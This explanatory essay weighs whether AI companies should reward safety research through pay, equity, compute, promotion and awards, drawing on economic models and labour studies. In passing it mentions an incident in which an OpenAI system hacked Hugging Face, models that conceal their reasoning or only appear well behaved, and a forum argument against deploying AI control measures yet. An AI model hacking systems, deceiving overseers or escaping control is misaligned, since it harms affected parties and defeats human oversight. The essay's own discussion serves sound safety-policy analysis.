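# Rewarding safety research inside AI companies: whether it is a sound incentive practice

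## What safety research is and how AI companies reward work

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) employ people to keep it from causing serious harm. Some of these companies describe the work as central to their purpose, which raises the question of whether they should reward the staff who do it, and with what. A reward is anything a company gives for work it values, including money, promotion, computing power, authority and public credit. The question matters most for frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general-purpose models. These include Anthropic, the maker of Claude; OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory; and Meta, which owns Facebook.

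A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, whose interests differ from its own and whose work it cannot fully observe. The usual remedies are to supervise the agent more closely and to reward it for doing what the principal wants. These remedies are hard to apply to safety research. If a team reports no sign of deception in a model, its manager cannot easily tell whether there was none to find or the team searched badly, and the team may not know either. The company is also an agent, since investors rely on it to make a profit and the public, which has no contract with it, relies on it to be cautious.

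Anthropic has written both of those duties into its legal form. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter commits it to a stated public purpose as well as to its shareholders. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic, requires such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects, and the stated purpose. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for Anthropic's first public sale of shares, gives that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose trustees have no financial stake can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. These arrangements don't determine how large a safety researcher's bonus should be. The share sale will bring new pressure to deliver profits, as ABC News noted in *Anthropic promises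 to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

### Safety research and capabilities research

Safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm, whether by accident or through misuse, while capabilities research is meant to make them able to do more. For example, training a small model to deceive and then checking whether existing safety methods catch the deception is safety research. Finding a way to make a model write better code for the same training cost is capabilities research.

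Plenty of research improves both safety and capabilities. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge a model's answers, and the developer then adjusts the model to produce more of the kind people judged helpful. Researchers first developed the method as a safety technique, according to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), but it also made models more useful to customers. A chatbot that does what people ask is less likely to insult them and easier to sell. Delaney and colleagues see no clear boundary between safety and capabilities research.

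The overlap is large. The same three researchers sorted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Work on better human feedback made up the largest share, at 39%. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to translate a model's internal numbers into concepts that people can read, made up 24%, and tests for dangerous capabilities made up 11%. Only one paper involved deliberately building misbehaving models to test safety methods on. The count leaves out unpublished work and is more than two years old, so the shares may be quite different now. A company that promises to reward safety research has to decide whether work on human feedback qualifies, and that decision would include or exclude 39% of the papers in this sample.

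### Three kinds of safety staff

"Safety staff" covers people with rather different jobs, and the same reward can help with one job and do damage in another.

Some safety staff are researchers who look for new methods, such as a way to detect that a model is concealing its reasoning. Their projects can run for years and often fail through no one's fault, so a yearly bonus for results suits this work badly. They need time, access to large models and enough chips to run experiments to do the work at all.

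Engineers build safeguards, such as filters that block requests for help with weapons and systems that monitor an AI agent and halt it. A manager can check how many harmful requests a filter misses and how many harmless ones it blocks by mistake. Ordinary bonuses and promotions suit this work about as well as they suit other software engineering, with the usual risk that people will try to improve the metrics rather than the safeguards.

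Risk evaluators judge how dangerous a model is, and their findings can delay or stop its release. Those findings are most valuable when colleagues least want to hear them. A bonus for shipping on time would reward evaluators for finding no problems. More money may matter less to them than protection from retaliation and a say in how the company responds to their findings.

One person may do all three jobs in a year, particularly on a small team. The distinction still matters when a company announces a reward for "safety", because companies seldom specify which of the jobs the reward covers.

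### The instruments of reward

Seven instruments cover most of what a company can offer. The table gives the usual arrangement for each; practice differs between companies.

| Reward | Who usually decides | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and bonus | Managers, within limits that executives set | Pay ranges in some job advertisements; top executives' pay at listed companies |
| Equity | The board or its pay committee | Company-wide totals, sometimes; individual grants only for top executives |
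| Promotion | Managers and review panels | Job titles, but rarely the criteria |
| Computing power and headcount | Senior executives | Very little, unless the company makes an announcement |
| Permission to publish | Research managers, with legal and security reviewers | The papers that appear, but not the ones held back |
| Authority over releases | The chief executive and the board | Formal rules, where the company publishes them; rarely the arguments over a particular model |
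| Awards | Executives | Whatever the company announces or employees leak |

**Salary and bonus.** There is little public evidence on pay for safety work. OpenAI listed one safety job at $555,000, according to *OpenAI Fills Safety Job Listed at $555,000 With Anthropic Hire* (2026), but this is a weak source because it is an AI-written digest of a news article. Executive pay is easier to check. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received $18 million for 2025 and its president, Daniela Amodei, received $16.4 million, mostly in stock and options, according to a Reuters report published by KSL as *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*. In 2026 the board promised both of them more stock, part of which depends on their staying at the company and part on the public share sale. Reuters mentions no safety condition, though a news summary could have left one out.

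**Equity** means shares, or rights to shares, whose value rises and falls with the company's. It usually vests, meaning employees receive it in portions over several years, so leaving early costs them money. At OpenAI, it is much larger than most salaries. Fortune (2026) put the company's stock pay at an average of $1.5 million per employee, about six times the inflation-adjusted figure for Google when it went public, and at roughly 46% of OpenAI's revenue. If the $555,000 figure above is right, the listed pay for that safety job was just over a third of the average employee's stock pay.

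OpenAI has also made equity quicker to obtain. In December 2025 it reportedly told staff that new hires would no longer have to work six months before their equity began to vest (Nusca, 2025, *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction*). Employees also do not have to wait for a stock-market listing to sell shares. *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors* (Clark, 2025) describes a planned sale by current and former staff. Equity gives safety staff, like other employees, a financial stake in the company's commercial success, which is a conflict of interest for those who evaluate risks.

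**Promotion** brings pay and authority, and it shows junior staff which careers offer advancement. A search found no 2026 statements by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta on promotion criteria, performance reviews or internal awards for safety work. The companies may well have such criteria in internal documents, but outsiders cannot currently tell whether a safety researcher at any of the four is promoted as fast as an equally able capabilities researcher.

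Researchers compete for **computing power and headcount** as keenly as for pay, because they cannot test their ideas without chips. In 2024 Fortune described how Meta and other large firms recruited AI experts by offering access to thousands of specialised chips, alongside pay packages that reportedly reached $10 million. Companies normally keep secret how they divide their chips between safety and capabilities teams. OpenAI made a rare public commitment in 2023, when it pledged computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems.

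Headcounts are nearly as obscure. In the opinion column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Olson calls the estimate rough, and it depends on where one draws the blurred line between safety and capabilities work. Counting everyone who works on human feedback would raise it.

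Scientists highly value **permission to publish** because they keep the credit for a paper when they change jobs. It is a form of recognition, meaning a reward of status or praise with little or no money. Companies' reasons for withholding it are not always self-serving. Delaney and colleagues mention the commercial cost of giving useful results to competitors, the danger of helping foreign governments, and the effort of writing a paper. Some safety findings would also help people who want to defeat the safeguards.

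In October 2026, after OpenAI dismissed several safety researchers, Nolan (2026) observed in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies also had sole control over what the public learned about their safety incidents. The dismissed researchers argued that safety workers would now be afraid to raise concerns. OpenAI defended the dismissals by alleging a "breach of trust" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026).

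**Authority over releases** is the power to delay a model, attach conditions to it or stop it. Giving a team a say over the product is one of the clearest ways to show that its work counts, though companies do not usually think of it as a reward. Most evaluators only advise the executives who make the decision. Anthropic's filing describes an unusual arrangement that concerns employees' authority more broadly. The company plans to issue its staff, apart from the co-founders, a special class of shares with no economic rights and a vote on certain limited matters. It reserves 50.1% of the general shareholder vote for an entity that its co-founders control, so the employees' shares do not give them control.

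**Awards** range from a mention at a staff meeting to very large sums. The most transparent ones go mainly to outsiders. A bug bounty, for example, is a standing offer to pay people who report security flaws. In November 2026, OpenAI raised its top payment for exceptional critical findings to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Anyone can look up this maximum before starting work. No comparable offer has surfaced for safety researchers employed by frontier AI companies, and the best-documented award they have received became public through the press.

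### OpenAI's special award of August 2025

The day before OpenAI launched its GPT-5 model, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a "special one-time award" in a Slack message to employees. The award was for researchers and software engineers in a handful of organisations within the company, including applied engineering (which builds products), scaling (which makes models larger and more capable) and safety. The Information first reported the bonuses. The Verge then obtained Altman's message, and Digitpatrox reproduced The Verge's account in full as *OpenAI gives some employees a 'special' multimillion-dollar bonus*.

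About 1,000 people, roughly a third of OpenAI's full-time workforce, qualified for the bonus, and the company had never before made such a payment to so many. The amount depended on role and seniority. The most sought-after researchers, who already earned millions of dollars a year, stood to receive mid-single-digit millions, and engineers could expect hundreds of thousands on average. OpenAI would pay the bonus quarterly over two years, and employees could choose stock, cash or a mixture. The Information had also reported earlier that the largest bonuses were in the millions, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Pays Bonuses Ranging Up To Millions of Dollars To 1,000 Researchers*.

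Altman explained that the company had been reviewing pay for technical teams "given the movement in the market". Meta had hired away several OpenAI researchers in the preceding weeks, including Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT. Elon Musk's xAI was also making aggressive offers, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, had recruited several of OpenAI's technical leaders for a new company, Thinking Machines. Paying in instalments over two years makes sense as a way to keep people, at least if those who leave forfeit the remainder, but The Verge did not report whether they do.

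The award was limited good news for safety staff. OpenAI put their organisation on the same list as the people who build its products and enlarge its models, while about two-thirds of the workforce got nothing. It would have had little reason to do that if it regarded safety as a public-relations expense. Yet safety researchers seem to have qualified because rivals wanted to hire them. Altman's stated reason for the award was what competitors were paying, and the published terms set no condition about safety results. The message thanked recipients for their "excellent work towards building AGI" (artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI that can do most of what people can).

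NDTV's *OpenAI Announces Quarterly Bonuses To 1,000 Employees Amid GPT-5 Rollout* lists applied engineering, scaling and safety as if they were the only groups included, but The Verge's report named them only as examples. Neither report breaks the money down by organisation, so a safety researcher may have received as much as a scaling researcher of equal rank, or much less. It is also unclear how many risk evaluators counted as researchers or software engineers. OpenAI declined to comment.

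## The argument that a company with a safety mission should reward safety work

Altman justified OpenAI's 2025 award by pointing to what competitors were paying. A company that describes safety as part of its purpose could give a different justification, which would hold even if no rival were hiring:

1. The company's stated purpose includes making AI safe.
2. Ordinary rewards favour launches and revenue, because both are visible and come soon. An accident that never happens leaves nothing to count.
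3. Staff respond to rewards.
4. Therefore, unless the company deliberately rewards safety work, effort will drift away from its purpose.

This argument is based on consistency, so it applies only to companies that have claimed to care about safety. It also doesn't specify what the reward should be.

### Equal treatment, a premium, or recognition alone

Under equal treatment, a safety researcher has the same pay, chance of promotion and claim on chips as an equally able capabilities researcher. A shared salary scale doesn't ensure this, because the safety researcher will move up more slowly if the promotion panel looks for shipped products.

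A company that offers a premium pays safety staff more than capabilities staff of equal ability. Recognition alone means praising safety staff without changing their pay, promotion prospects or access to computing power.

The premises are that the company rewards launches more than safety work, so they most directly support rewarding the two equally. They support a premium for safety work only if the company would still do too little of it under equal rewards. They support relying on recognition alone only if praise can outweigh everything else the company gives employees, which is hard to believe of OpenAI, given the size of its stock pay.

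### Whether the purpose includes safety

Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists five aims against which the company will assess itself every year, the first being that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". OpenAI's charter is less direct. Its mission, quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, though the charter also expresses concern about a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". Someone at OpenAI could sincerely hold that shipping useful products quickly is how to benefit humanity, so the premise that the company has a safety mission is weaker for OpenAI than for Anthropic.

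Even Anthropic's commitment to safety looks different in different documents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the company's share-sale filing played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Companies write such filings for investors, so the tone is weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, contends that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment gives it licence to favour its commercial interests. The argument from consistency survives both criticisms because it requires only that a company act on what it has said in public, whether or not it was sincere.

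### Whether ordinary rewards neglect safety

Companies have a commercial reason to invest in safety, because a chatbot that gives dangerous advice drives customers away and invites lawsuits. Felstead accepts that there may be a profit motive for safe AI if the market or the fear of regulation demands it, but argues that fierce competition can distort how companies weigh the costs and benefits. Companies also sometimes accept delays for the sake of safety. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites Anthropic's statement that it has delayed releases and limited early access to models so that safety measures could keep up.

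Safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing power between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This is the one public figure for how a frontier AI company divides its research computing power. Anthropic volunteered the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that the public use such figures to follow AI development. For comparison, Yoshua Bengio and other prominent researchers, whom Gan cites, have called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

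The 6% figure doesn't prove that effort has drifted, because it covers a single week, it rests on what Gan describes as best-effort labels, and nobody knows the right share. Outside rules don't set a share either. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed a White House accord on monitoring their models, but Gan points out that it reserves no computing power for safety research.

Economic theory gives a reason to expect too little safety work even where safety is profitable. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. In its example, the firms are travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, it damages the agency's reputation but, by assumption, not the provider's.

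The game has four steps. The provider decides how much safety training to give the model. Each firm then bargains with the provider over the fee for access. Next, each firm decides how much safety training to add using its own data, and finally the firms compete for customers. Leaving fees aside, each unit that a firm produces costs it

a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β

Here n is the amount of safety data that the provider trains on and k is the amount that the firm adds. The cost with a perfectly trained model is a. The penalty for imperfect training is b, and β determines how fast extra data reduces that penalty. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data helps a travel agency less than the agency's own data does.

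Extra training by the provider lowers costs for every firm, so each firm is willing to pay more for access. But the provider bears the whole cost of its training and gets only a fraction φ of that gain through bargaining, so it does too little. If the firms pay a subscription and would still do some safety training of their own, the provider does only φ^(1/(1−ρ)) times as much training as would maximise the industry's total profit, or a quarter as much when φ and ρ are both one half. The firms would collectively gain by paying for more, but negotiating fees separately doesn't achieve this. Making the provider share the firms' existing liability for accidents wouldn't help, because the provider would recover the cost through higher fees.

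In Tsoy's model, products need not be less safe when the provider does only a quarter of the best amount of training, because each firm tops up the provider's training to a fixed level. Until the provider passes that level, any training it adds replaces training the firms would have done, so the shortfall costs the industry money.

Tsoy's model also covers only everyday errors, such as toxic language and unqualified advice. The incentives to prevent catastrophic risks are probably weaker. The public would bear much of the harm but doesn't negotiate a fee with the provider, and a customer such as a travel agency won't fund extra research on whether a model might escape human control. A company that cared only about profit would leave this research underfunded, but one with a wider purpose has a reason to make up the shortfall. This is the best available support for the extra premise needed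 to justify a premium.

The third premise, that staff respond to rewards, is generally true, though they don't always respond as the employer intended. Still, drift isn't inevitable, because executives can assign people and chips to safety directly, and a company can hire people who would do the work anyway. Drift is most likely where staff can choose their own projects or move between teams, as researchers often can.

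### Whether more safety work lowers the risk

The argument also assumes that more safety work makes AI safer. Gan's model shows how that might happen. A company divides its chips among capabilities research, safety research and serving customers. The model covers the 18 months in which AI goes from automating coding to surpassing top human experts. The catastrophe it models is a permanent loss of human control over AI.

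The danger grows as models become more capable. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which multiplies the danger by e^(−S), so raising S by about 0.69 halves all later danger. At the starting allocation, half of the learning comes from studying models the company has released, which needs no dedicated chips. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

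Gan then asks what a regulator could achieve if customers gave up at most 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the period.

| Allocation | Capabilities | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Larger, constant safety share | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Safety share large at first, then cut back | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |

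Nearly tripling safety's share raises the speed of learning by about 36%. By month 18, the danger is roughly 12% of what it would be without the knowledge gained, compared with 21% at the starting share. Spending early works better because early knowledge protects everything that follows and customers lose less while models are still weak. If the company adjusts the shares in twelve stages instead of two, the chance of catastrophe falls to 51%. If the initial chance is 25% rather than 75%, the same approach lowers it to about 14%.

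These results depend on judgements that Gan borrowed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The 75% comes from that example, and so does the 40% chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause at the start, which Gan uses to set how productive safety research is. Because the model assumes that safety research works and calculates how much a given amount would help, it can't be evidence that the research works.

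The results are much worse under less favourable assumptions. If the danger persists after the 18 months, a larger constant safety share still leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe. If the company learned nothing from safety research, moving chips to it from capabilities research would increase the risk, because the company would spend longer at each dangerous level of capability.

Any extra chips for safety research also have to be taken from another use. In Gan's baseline they come from serving customers, but if capabilities research takes more than 64% of computing power, they should come from capabilities research instead. Gan concludes that they should come from capabilities research, because at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went on something other than paying customers. But that 73% includes free users and internal use, so the actual share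 for capabilities research could be below 64%.

The model is relevant to rewarding safety work with computing power, but hardly at all to rewarding it with pay, because a bonus doesn't give a team more chips to run experiments on. A safety team with generous salaries and 5% of the chips would still be at Gan's starting point, unless the money attracted researchers who could do more with those chips.

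### Safety as everyone's duty

Some people object to rewarding a safety team because they think everyone at the company should be responsible for safety. If a separate team gets the credit, a product engineer who used to check for risky behaviour may leave it to that team.

In Tsoy's model, a rough parallel, firms do less safety training when the provider does more, but the total never falls. This is only partly reassuring. Travel agencies keep adding training because they pay for accidents, while an engineer whose bonus depends on launching on time may pay nothing for them and stop checking. A company that rewards specialists therefore needs to keep assessing everyone else on safety too, for example by counting the harm a product causes against the team that launched it.

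The objection is weaker for research. Even a very conscientious product team is unlikely to invent a way to detect that a model is concealing its reasoning. That takes people who can work on the problem for years, and they need that work to lead to a career.

### Work that would have happened anyway

Another objection is that companies already pay for the safety work they need. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents a simple model in which a company funds safety until another dollar spent on it would bring the same commercial benefit as another dollar spent on capabilities. In this model, someone who joins to do commercially useful safety work adds roughly nothing, because the company would otherwise have found someone else to do it. A talented recruit might even do slight harm by saving the company money that it then spends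 on advancing capabilities.

The post allows for exceptions. The model applies much less to work that reduces catastrophic risk but has little commercial value. People who care about that risk may also do the same job better than people who only want good safety metrics.

Another reply to the objection is that the model treats the company's demand for safety as fixed. That makes sense for a person choosing a job or a donor choosing a project, but a company that rewards safety beyond what profit justifies is changing that demand. The objection still applies when a company rewards work it would have paid for anyway, such as filters that its business customers insist on.

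The same post describes a second equilibrium, which works like a thermostat. Visible accidents worry companies and governments, so they put more effort into safety. Accidents then become less common, people relax, and the effort falls again. The post's main example is an incident in which an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident gave companies much stronger commercial reasons to invest in safety. On this view, a safety team that prevents a small accident may also prevent the alarm that would have led to more safety work, including government action. The post tentatively concludes that companies should not yet use AI control, meaning safeguards that contain a model nobody can trust, because today's models are too weak to take over and people can learn from their accidents.

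This would be a strange policy for a company with a safety mission, because it would expose people to accidents they never agreed to in the hope that governments would draw the right lesson. The post itself describes the thermostat as slow and jerky. The thermostat also stops working once an AI could take over, since a failure at that point would come too late to serve as a warning.

The thermostat effect, in which visible problems prompt more safety work, has another weakness that supports rewarding safety research. It misses problems people can't see, such as a model that has learned to appear well behaved. Research into hidden problems therefore doesn't replace effort that visible accidents would have prompted. When researchers demonstrate such a problem, they warn others without an accident having to happen first.

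### Safety work that speeds up capabilities

As with human feedback, the safety research a company rewards may sometimes also advance capabilities. This drawback does not always outweigh the benefits. Even when Gan assumes that safety work also advances capabilities, a constant safety share of 14.5% lowers the chance of catastrophe in the model from 75% to 58.7%.

A company's response to greater safety could do more damage. Drivers largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously, according to a 1975 study that Trammell's *Notes on risk compensation* cites. Trammell applies the idea to an AI company that chooses how capable a system to deploy. The company maximises

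(chance of survival) × (C + v)

where C is capability and v is the value of life without AI, with catastrophe counting as zero. In the simplest version, the chance of survival is e^(−C/S), where S is now the amount of safety work. The company's best choice is C = S − v, or no deployment at all if S is below v.

Suppose v is 1. With one unit of safety work, the company deploys nothing and survival is certain. With two units, it deploys a system and the chance of survival is 61%. With four units, it deploys a more capable system and the chance falls to 47%. The extra safety work makes catastrophe more likely because it makes deployment worthwhile. If v is zero, so that life without AI is as bad as catastrophe, the chance of survival stays at 37% however much safety work anyone does.

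These results are extreme because the model lets the benefits of capability grow without limit. Trammell expects a U-shaped pattern when the benefits are bounded, and gives aircraft as an example. Almost nobody would fly if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, so early safety improvements led to more crashes in total. Later improvements greatly reduced the chance of a crash on each flight. Trammell takes no position on the size of the effect for AI.

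*When is AI safety research harmful*, another post on the Forum, raises a related worry. Developers may accept more risk than is good for society but still refuse to exceed some limit of their own. Safety research could bring a system's risk just under that limit, and so lead them to release a system they should have kept back.

If executives treat each safety improvement as permission to release something more dangerous, withholding rewards from safety researchers is a poor remedy, because executives decide what to deploy. A fixed limit on risk is not enough if it is too lax, since the company can increase capabilities until it reaches the limit again.

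### The case for equal treatment

Companies that claim a safety purpose should treat safety work and other work equally. This must include promotion criteria and access to computing power, because equal salaries alone would leave much of the bias against safety work in place. Staff outside the safety team must remain responsible for the safety of what they build. The company also needs release standards strict enough to prevent it from using each gain in safety to justify releasing a riskier model. Otherwise, better-rewarded safety research could leave the public no safer.

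A premium is defensible for a narrower group of people, those whose work reduces severe risks but brings in little revenue. Tsoy's gap is probably widest for them. The company would have to distinguish their work from research that mainly improves its products, which is difficult when research does both, as work on human feedback does. A premium for anything labelled "safety" would pay extra for work that the market already rewards.

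These premises do not support rewarding safety work with recognition alone. Recognition is a reasonable addition to equal treatment, but a safety researcher with an award and no chips is still worse off than a colleague who works on capabilities.

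## How rewards affect who does safety research and why they do it

Treating safety and capabilities research equally would probably change who applies for safety jobs, who moves into them from other work and who stays. It might also change why people do the work. Researchers have studied these effects in biologists, health workers, schoolchildren and volunteers, but hardly at all in AI researchers, who earn far more than any of these groups.

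### Pay and the people it attracts

Some scientists accept less money for work they want to do. The economist Scott Stern showed this in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing the job offers that postdoctoral biologists received. Employers that let scientists pursue and publish their own research tended to offer lower salaries than employers that did not.

Comparing average salaries would be misleading, because the ablest scientists can get both freedom and high pay. Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides, gives the model behind Stern's test. A scientist of ability γ earns γ in a job without science. In a job with science, the wage is

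γ + γ(φβ − α)

Here α is the scientist's taste for science, β is what the firm earns from the science, and φ is the share of those earnings that goes to the scientist. The job with science pays less whenever α is larger than φβ.

Suppose that a job that lets a scientist do science pays 20% less than the same scientist could earn without it. Without science, one scientist could earn $100,000 and a more able one could earn $200,000. If firms offer science only to the abler scientist, jobs with science pay $160,000 and the others pay $100,000, so science seems to raise wages. Stern avoided this mistake by comparing different offers to the same person, and found that the offers with more science paid less, even among employers outside universities.

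An AI company could save money by paying safety researchers less than capabilities researchers of equal ability, since people who care about safety might accept lower pay. But it would lose able people who are only moderately committed. If a safety job paid 20% less than OpenAI's average stock award of $1.5 million, the person taking it would give up $300,000 a year. Stern's biologists also got the freedom to do and publish research in return for lower pay, which a safety researcher without chips or permission to publish doesn't get.

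The opposite worry is that generous rewards attract people who don't care about the purpose. Zambia's health ministry had this worry in 2010, when it was creating a new job for community health workers. A ministry official asked two economists whether putting the workers on a career ladder would attract people with less sense of community, according to the American Economic Association's *Does offering more career advancement attract less motivated workers?*

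Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) addressed this question with an experiment in *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?*. The government wanted two workers for each of 167 rural communities. The researchers randomly split 48 districts into two equal groups. Recruitment posters in one group promoted the chance to become a nurse or a clinical officer, and posters in the other promoted service to the community. All recruits then trained together for a year and learned about the same career prospects. Because everyone now had the same incentives, later differences in their work should reflect who had joined.

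The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results (an average of 24.8 points against 23.3), and more of them hoped for a higher-ranked job (25% against 19%). The career applicants scored slightly lower on prosociality, meaning concern for the community (an average of 2.34 against 2.51). That gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24), so the paper's summary overstates the evidence when it describes them as less prosocial. There was no gap among the applicants with the best exam results, and local panels hired mostly from that group.

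The workers whom the career posters attracted made 29% more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. In the communities they served, the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower.

Ashraf and colleagues explain the result by what applicants could earn elsewhere. A very able person has other good options, and will apply for a modestly paid public job only out of concern for the public. In a simplified version of their example, an applicant has ability a and concern for the community s, measured from 0 to 1, and the job has material benefits M. The job is worth s² + as + M to the applicant, and the best alternative is worth a² + a.

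Ignoring the cost of applying and the risk of rejection, a person whose ability is 1.4 applies at pay (M) of 1 only if their concern for the community (s) is at least 0.99. If M is 2, the minimum falls to 0.66, and once M reaches 3.36, even someone with no concern for the community applies. Modest pay therefore deters able people who don't care about the community, but they apply once the job pays as well as their alternatives.

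The Zambian data are consistent with this explanation but don't confirm it, because the estimates for applicants of different ability are imprecise. About half of the eligible population had no paid work, so good alternatives may have been rare.

Frontier AI companies pay so well that a talented researcher with no interest in safety is unlikely to find a much better offer in another industry, so pay probably doesn't keep such people out. Within a company, though, if safety and capabilities jobs pay the same, researchers who don't care about safety have no financial reason to choose safety work, while those who care have their own reason. Paying more for safety work would give researchers who don't care about it a reason to switch. That counts against a broad premium, although it matters less for work whose quality a manager can check, such as building filters.

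Ashraf and colleagues cite two other studies that found different effects of higher pay. Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi found that higher civil-service salaries attracted better-qualified candidates who were just as prosocial. Deserranno found that the expectation of higher earnings discouraged prosocial people from applying to a charity whose workers both sold goods and promoted health. High pay may have made the job look mainly commercial. The charity's job is more like work at an AI company because it combined a social purpose with commerce.

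### Moving researchers from other fields

A company can also fill its safety teams with people who already work on something else. Evidence from medicine suggests that this is expensive. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) holds grant competitions on narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children, each offering roughly $2–3 million. The economist Kyle Myers studied whether scientists were more likely to apply when the topic was closer to their earlier work.

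The calculation estimates a scientist's chance of applying from the topic's similarity to their own work, the money available, and the number of rivals likely to apply. Larger sums attract more rivals, so leaving rivals out would make the effect of money look smaller than it is. Comparing the effects of similarity and money then gives the amount needed to make up for an unfamiliar topic.

Myers's *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019) reported that scientists would have to expect about $4 million to change 30% of what they studied. None of the NIH's common grants is that large. The later slides put the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10% more money moves a scientist's topic by about 1%. Similarity to a scientist's earlier work had a much stronger effect than money. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reported that a topic in the closest 1% to that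 work had roughly 100 times the effect of one at the 80th percentile.

The money in these competitions funded research rather than the scientists' own pay, so the closest equivalent in an AI company is chips and staff. Changing topic is probably easier in AI than in biomedicine. Someone who trains models on human feedback can start a safety project with the same tools and much of the same knowledge, while a biologist may need a new laboratory. Still, the similarity between old and new topics is likely to matter in AI too, so a company would probably get more from inviting the capabilities researchers whose work is closest to safety than from offering the same bonus to everyone.

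The abstract of *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) suggests that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than make up for the grants' extra cost. To measure the grants' effects, Myers compared applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the target topic. Myers wrote in 2019 that both effects faded after four to five years, but the 2024 slides describe the changes of direction as persistent. Given this uncertainty, a company that wants people to stay in safety research shouldn't assume that one funded project will keep them there.

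Competition gives researchers another reason to stay in commercial fields. Myers presents a model by Daron Acemoglu in which a scientist divides time between a technology that sells now and a neglected one that will sell only if demand shifts. If another scientist improves on the neglected technology before it pays off, the original scientist earns nothing more from it, but society still gains because the later work builds on the earlier.

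Suppose demand has an even chance of shifting, a success doubles a technology's quality, and the chance of success rises with the square root of the time spent. If rivals overtake half of all improvements, the scientist spends about 4% of their time on the neglected technology, while the best share for society is about 16%. If rivals overtake 80% of improvements, the scientist's share falls to about 1% and the best share for society rises to about 18%.

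Research on severe risks resembles a neglected technology. Customers have little reason to fund it until models become more dangerous, and AI companies overtake one another so quickly that one investing now may fall behind before demand arrives. But some researchers stay in a neglected field because they like it or because it would be hard to leave, so their skills are ready when demand arrives. Safety research has depended heavily on such people, and a company can support them with long appointments and a guaranteed supply of chips.

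Public prizes may bring in more people than grants do. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007, and 11,539 topics associated with the winners. They matched each topic with five others from the same discipline that had grown at the same rate over the previous ten years on six measures, including papers, citations and the number of newcomers.

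The topics grew faster from the year after the prize. Ten years later, they had 40% more papers than the matched topics, 37% more newcomers and 47% more of the discipline's most-cited scientists. They also kept 55% more of the scientists already working on them. Nearly half of the newcomers were publishing for the first time. Recruiting people at the start of their careers avoids having to persuade established researchers to change fields.

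Jin and colleagues describe the link as non-causal. Prize committees may recognise promising topics before their growth is visible in the data. The researchers also counted every topic on which a winner had published at least ten papers, which could include topics unrelated to the prize. About 60% of the topics grew more than their matches, so a prize did not guarantee extra growth.

Prize money was only weakly related to growth. It was associated with a 1.9% increase in extra citation growth, compared with about 15% for a typical difference in how recent the winning work was. NIH funding did not explain the pattern either, since grants stayed flat after the prize in the 2,853 topics that could be checked. Attention to promising new work seems to matter more than the prize money.

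A company award would work like these prizes only if people outside the company could learn what earned it. OpenAI named no safety topic for its 2025 award, which became public through leaks, so a student choosing a field could learn from it only that OpenAI pays well. If a company gave an award for a particular published method, the student could learn which problem to work on and what a good solution looks like.

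### Rewards that people take as control or as appreciation

Rewards can also affect the people who already do safety research. They may crowd out intrinsic motivation, meaning that they reduce a person's wish to do a task for its own sake or for its purpose.

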